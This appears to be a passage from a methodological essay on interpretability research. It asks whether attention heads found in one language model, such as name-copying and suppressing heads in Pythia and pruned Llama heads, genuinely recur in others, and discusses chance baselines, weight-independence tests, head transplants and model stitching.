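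Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed three Pythia models as they learned to complete the indirect-object sentences about John and Mary. Early in training, the models scored the name that appears twice above the right one. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active, while the heads that would later suppress it had barely developed. At the end of training, Dahiya and Blondin replaced each head's output with its average. They then picked the head whose replacement most reduced the margin between the right name and the repeated one, and measured what that head does.

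| Model | Suppressing head | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on that name's logit | Fall in margin without the head | Accuracy without the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.93 | −6.22 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.34 | −2.10 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.53 | −7.27 | 1.59 | 99% |

If a suppressing head has to give the repeated name more than half its attention, two of the three models have one. With a cut-off of 0.3, all three do. Both cut-offs sound reasonable, so a researcher who picked one after seeing these figures would be choosing how many of the models have a suppressing head.

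Dahiya and Blondin point out that they selected these heads for the size of their effect, so the large drops in the margin are not independent confirmation. They were stricter with the copying heads, which they found using one set of names and sentence templates and tested on another. Comparisons between models likewise need to take the definition from one model and test it on another.

### Independent origins

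If one model inherited its weights from another, finding the same head in both doesn't show whether training would produce that head twice. The Llama models in the six-model ablation study illustrate this problem. Bair and colleagues found three general-purpose heads in Llama-3.1-8B (L0H31, L1H29 and L1H31), and all three are among the four they found in Llama-3.2-1B. Each model has 32 heads per layer, and the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If two second-layer heads were drawn at random from each model, the chance that both pairs had the same numbers would be 1 in 496.

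The explanation is that the models share an origin. According to its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, which means removing parts of the network and adjusting what remains. It then trained the pruned models to match the outputs of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, a technique called distillation. L1H29 in the smallest model is therefore probably a trimmed version of L1H29 in the largest.

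Descent could also explain why the general-purpose heads in the Llama models tend to be among the last in their layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 24 heads per layer, and its general-purpose heads are L0H22, L0H23 and L1H23. If pruning kept the heads in order, a head near the end of a 32-head layer would still be near the end after the layer was cut to 24. The Qwen models, which have a different origin, fit the pattern less well. Their general-purpose heads are number 3 of 28 and number 27 of 40.

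An inherited head can still change its role. Removing L1H31 hardly affects Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, but it lowers the 1-billion-parameter model's score by 21.8 points, to about chance.

The mathematics heads look more like a two-head mechanism that recurs across models. Searches with two different benchmarks both found L15H13 and L16H21 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the same two searches both found L14H10 and L16H22 in Llama-3.2-3B. The smaller model descends from the larger one, so it may have inherited the mechanism, but inheritance does not fully explain the match. The two heads are in adjacent layers in the larger model and have a layer between them in the smaller one. If Meta removed whole layers and kept the rest in order, at least one head in the smaller model must descend from a head outside the larger model's pair. Settling the matter would require tracing the weights and testing what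 both heads read.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to trace weights through the MLPs. In Llama and many similar models, each MLP neuron multiplies two signals computed with separate weight matrices. The method matches the neurons of two models twice, once with each signal. If one model descends from the other, both matchings pair each neuron with its counterpart, so they agree. If the models have separate origins, the matchings should be unrelated.

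Zhu and colleagues ran this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B design. The test value was practically zero for all 69 related pairs and spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs. They also used the test to identify which layers of Llama-3.1-8B the layers of the two smaller models came from. Researchers comparing heads could use it to screen their models for relatedness, although it does not trace the heads themselves.

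However, their definition of independence is too weak for that comparison. They count two models as independent if their starting weights were randomised separately, even if one model learned to imitate the other's outputs. A head that recurs in such an imitator shows that learning the behaviour tends to produce the head, but not that ordinary training on text would produce either the behaviour or the head.

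The six models that Bair and colleagues studied have at most four independent origins, because the three Llamas are related and count as one.

### Matches better than chance

A search for a matching head tries many candidates, and some may pass by luck. If an unrelated head passes the test with probability $p$, and $n$ heads pass or fail independently, the probability of at least one false match is

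$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.01$, searching all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small gives a false match 76% of the time, compared with 11% when searching only the 12 heads of one layer. In a model with 1,024 heads, about ten unrelated heads would pass.

Repeating the search in more models may not rule out false matches if each model has many candidate heads. With 144 candidates per model, a researcher would find a false match in all five models 26% of the time. With 12 candidates per model, this would happen about once in 50,000 tries. To keep the risk of a false match in a single 144-head model below 5%, the test must pass only about one in 2,800 unrelated heads.

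Restricting the search to one layer is therefore valuable, but the researcher needs a reason to choose that layer before looking, and will miss a true counterpart one layer away. In their seed runs, Bali and colleagues found that scores rose slightly when heads could match across layers, which they attributed simply to the larger pool of candidates.

Researchers don't know $p$ beforehand, so they have to estimate it from control heads. The best controls resemble the target heads. Dahiya and Blondin built 200 control sets for their copying heads in Pythia-160M, using other heads from the same layers that were similar on six measurements, such as attention to each name and the size of the head's output. At the model's low point in training, replacing the copying heads improved the margin by 1.09, while replacing a control set changed it by −0.02 to 0.06. The result was clear in this model but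 marginal in a separately trained model of the same size, where the copying heads improved the margin by 0.319 and the most effective control set improved it by 0.316.

The number of controls also limits how strong the evidence can be. *The Key Handoff* (2026), a study of retrieval in models that combine attention with other kinds of layer, reports that eight selected heads beat all 63 random sets of eight heads. This gives a p-value of 1/64, the lowest possible with that many controls.

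Both studies used these controls within one model. To compare models, researchers could take ordinary heads from the original model that are in the same layer as the target head and have similar attention, then find the best match for each in the new model. The target recurs only if its best match is better than nearly all of the ordinary heads' best matches.

### What a head reads, writes and changes

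A match between heads in two models should cover what each head reads, what it writes and what happens when researchers remove it. Two heads can attend to the same token but copy different information from it, or they may write the same information but select it by different rules. If only the damage from removal matches, the two models may simply each have an important head.

Attention is only indirect evidence of what a head reads. Dahiya and Blondin tested the copying heads more directly. They left the prompt unchanged, but at the first mention of the repeated name, they replaced the value vectors these heads read with vectors from a prompt that had the other name there. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name in all four models they tested. This shows that the heads carry the identity of the name and do not just happen to raise its logit. Because the test measures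 changes in the logits of particular names, researchers can run it in any model without translating one model's internal directions into another's.

The effect of removing a head is harder to compare, because it depends on the rest of the model. In the official Pythia-160M, the copying heads hurt performance early in training but later became useful. Comparing a half-trained model with a finished one could therefore miss a real match. Researchers should compare models that do the task about equally well, and record what a head writes separately from whether it helps.

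### A different number of heads

A transformer's designers decide how many heads it has, how large they are and whether they share keys and values. A component that depends on those decisions may reflect the design more than the computation.

Suppose researchers train three models on the same data, each with a layer width of 768, but divide each layer into 6 heads of 128 dimensions in the first model, 12 of 64 in the second, and 24 of 32 in the third. If a single head performs the same operation in all three, that is good evidence that the head is a unit. If two heads share the operation in the 24-head model, or one head combines it with another operation in the 6-head model, the operation recurs but is divided among heads differently. A small head may also lack the capacity for the operation, so the experiment needs further models that vary the number of heads while keeping their size fixed.

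Bali and colleagues have done part of this comparison. They trained models with 8 and with 16 heads per layer but compared each model only with others of the same design. Their score would also work for comparing models of different designs, as long as the models split text into the same tokens.

The effect of sharing keys and values needs a separate test. Bair and colleagues found five heads for arithmetic in Llama-3.2-1B, and three of them (L11H13, L11H14 and L11H15) belong to one group that shares keys and values. The researchers suggest that several heads may use the same key-value subspace in parallel, in which case the natural component might be the group. Training a matched model in which each head has its own keys and values would show whether the three heads still act together.

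### Recurrence compared with other units

Attention heads could recur reliably across models and still be a poor choice of unit if another unit recurs more reliably. To show that heads are the better choice, researchers would have to measure both in the same training runs, on the same text and with the same matching rule.

The existing figures do not allow a direct comparison between attention heads and autoencoder features. In Pythia-160M, 42% of features reappeared across two autoencoders trained on the same model, while the stability of about 0.70 for middle-layer heads is an average similarity between separately trained models. Autoencoder features vary across training runs both because the model changes and because the autoencoder is retrained. Researchers would have to train several autoencoders on the model from each run to separate these effects.

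The comparison also has to allow for the number and breadth of the units. A dictionary with 32,768 features offers far more chances for a lucky match than a layer with 12 heads, so each kind of unit needs its own chance baseline. A unit as broad as a whole attention layer would recur under almost any loose description, such as "moves information between tokens", but that would not make layers the right units for explaining a particular task. A fair test might measure how well the counterpart found in one run predicts the effect of removing the original in another, comparing only units with similarly large effects.

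### Predictions about a new model

Researchers can describe any set of known examples in a way that fits them all. A falsifiable prediction about a model nobody has examined guards against this.

Dahiya and Blondin's results suggest what might be predictable. In nine further runs of Pythia-160M with different seeds, data orders or starting weights, accuracy fell below chance every time, with an average low of 27.7%. In two GPT-2 models trained by a Stanford group, different heads eventually suppressed the repeated name, but the order of development was similar. After 1,500 training steps, replacing the head that would later suppress the name had almost no effect. By the end of training, replacing it lowered the margin by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other.

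The order in which the computations developed therefore recurred more consistently than the position of the head. A prediction that suppression would happen late would have been right, even though the number of the suppressing head changed. The evidence for the detailed account is narrower. Dahiya and Blondin claim only a related pattern, not the same circuit, in GPT-2 and in OLMo-1B, a model from another family.

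A useful prediction about a head would give its approximate depth, what it attends to and how much removing it harms performance. It should also include something that does not follow from the task. Any model that solves the indirect-object task must favour the right name, so predicting this correctly is little evidence about the model's parts. Predicting that the head which suppresses repeated names will also suppress repeated colours is riskier, so success would be stronger evidence.

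### Model stitching and head transplants

A more demanding test is to put a component from one model into another and see whether it still works. Dahiya and Blondin did this between two points in the same training run. They copied the suppressing head's query, key, value and output weights from the end of training into the same head at the model's low point, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Model | Margin before | Margin after | Margin at the end of training reached | Accuracy after |
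|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 35% of the way | 69% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 68% of the way | 89% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 41% of the way | 81% |

This is strong evidence that one head's weights contain much of what the early model lacks. But both versions of the head come from the same training run, so the directions the transplanted head depends on were probably in roughly the same place in the early model, whereas separately trained models don't share a coordinate system.

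To move a head between them, researchers would first have to translate its weights. Suppose a matrix $R$ converts model A's residual stream into model B's, so that $x_B\approx x_AR$. A head from A with QK part $\Omega$ and OV part $W_VW_O$ would need these replacements in B:

$$\Omega'=R^{-1}\,\Omega\,(R^{-1})^\top,\qquad (W_VW_O)'=R^{-1}\,W_VW_O\,R$$

The head would then attend and write in B as it did in A, as far as the translation is accurate. If $m_B$ is B's normal margin, $m_0$ its margin without its own version of the head, and $m_T$ its margin with A's head in that place, the share of the function restored is

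$$\frac{m_T-m_0}{m_B-m_0}$$

The control would be unrelated heads from A, translated with the same $R$. Researchers would also have to fit $R$ on text that doesn't come from the task, because a translation trained on the task might learn to do part of it.

Model stitching uses a similar translation but exchanges whole blocks of layers. It joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) traces the idea to Lenc and Vedaldi's 2015 comparison of image-recognition networks. It also reports that in 2021 Bansal and others used a single linear layer to join networks trained by very different methods, and lost only 2 to 5% in accuracy.

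*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) extends this to language models of different sizes. The researchers used the maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, probes (small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) and steering vectors (directions added to the activations to change behaviour). Some probes and steering vectors worked without further training, and transferred autoencoders needed less training than new ones. In GPT-2, some features with specific functions kept their roles. The researchers joined only models from the same family that share a tokenizer, so these results are only weak evidence about models from different developers.

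The trained map can make two networks look more compatible than they are, since its training rewards anything that improves the result. The joining procedure can also reduce performance and make them look less compatible. *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026), which compares two networks for classifying particle jets in physics, describes a control for this second problem. The experimenters join each network to itself at the same depth through the same kind of map, a 128-by-128 matrix. Any performance lost this way comes from the procedure, so only additional loss when joining the two networks counts as a difference between them.

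Successful stitching is evidence that different runs put similar information into the residual stream. It does not show that they have similar heads, because later layers receive only the sum of what earlier components wrote. Two networks could stitch together perfectly even if one used a single head for a job and the other used three.

Aligning individual units has given less encouraging results. If two unrelated models had learned many of the same MLP neurons, Zhu and colleagues' test should have wrongly classified them as related, because both of its matchings would have paired each neuron with its counterpart. It did not do so for any of the 141 unrelated pairs. For two OLMo models trained on the same dataset from different initial weights, the test value after 18 billion tokens was 0.027, far from the near-zero values of related models. The test compares only neurons in corresponding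 layers, and attention heads might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that networks can be compatible as wholes without having the same individual parts.

### Shared data and architecture

Even if a head meets all seven requirements, a sceptic could still object that most language models learn from similar text with similar architectures, so they were bound to develop similar heads. The recurrence would then be evidence about the shared text and architectures, but not about the true parts of a computation.

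The objection is correct that recurrence does not prove that every intelligent system would need the component. Recurrence also does not prove that the component belongs to the true way of dividing the model, because several different divisions could all recur. But if the same head appears from many random starting points, the data and architecture reliably produce it, and researchers can expect it in the next model trained under those conditions. The component is then natural in a limited sense, which justifies applying a finding from one model to another, as long as researchers specify which models they mean.

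Trott argues that the field should make progress by working out which features of a model's design lead to which mechanisms. Shared causes are then part of the explanation. He also asks what would count as a representative sample of language models. There is no obvious answer, so a claim about "transformers" based on a few English-language models from two developers should be limited to models of that kind.

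Researchers can test how far the naturalness extends by varying the data and keeping the architecture fixed, or by doing the reverse. Trott cites Zhang and others, who found similar circuits in models trained on different languages, which suggests that some mechanisms do not depend on the details of one language. Changing the architecture can show whether an operation depends on attention heads. Mamba performs induction without any attention heads, so induction is natural in a broader sense than induction heads are.

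If a task can be solved in only a few ways, as induction can, a component that recurs across models is no less natural, but its recurrence is weak evidence about other components.

### Possible outcomes

The table lists possible results of a comparison and the strongest conclusion each would justify. Every row after the second assumes that the models have independent origins.

| Result | What it would support |
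|---|---|
| Each model has a few important heads, but their jobs are unknown | Tasks can depend on few heads, which need not have anything in common |
| Heads match only in models that inherited the same weights | Pruning and further training can preserve heads; no evidence that training produces them again |
| The best matches are no better than those of control heads | No evidence that the heads recur |
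| Heads match in what they attend to but not in what they write | Models share a rule for where to look, but not a whole component |
| The same operation recurs, but a different number or arrangement of heads performs it | The operation is natural in those models, and the single head is not its unit |
| Heads match in what they read, write and change, but only in models with the same number and size of heads | The heads are natural components relative to that design |
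| Heads also recur when the design changes, but other units recur equally well | Heads are natural components and one useful division among several |
| Heads recur more reliably than other units, and predictions about new models succeed | Heads are the best available units for the jobs tested, though not necessarily for others |
| A translated head works in an independently trained model, and control heads do not | The two models have interchangeable parts for that job |
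| Every known alternative fails to recur, across many jobs and architectures that have heads | Strong support for heads as preferred units, but still no proof of a single true basis |
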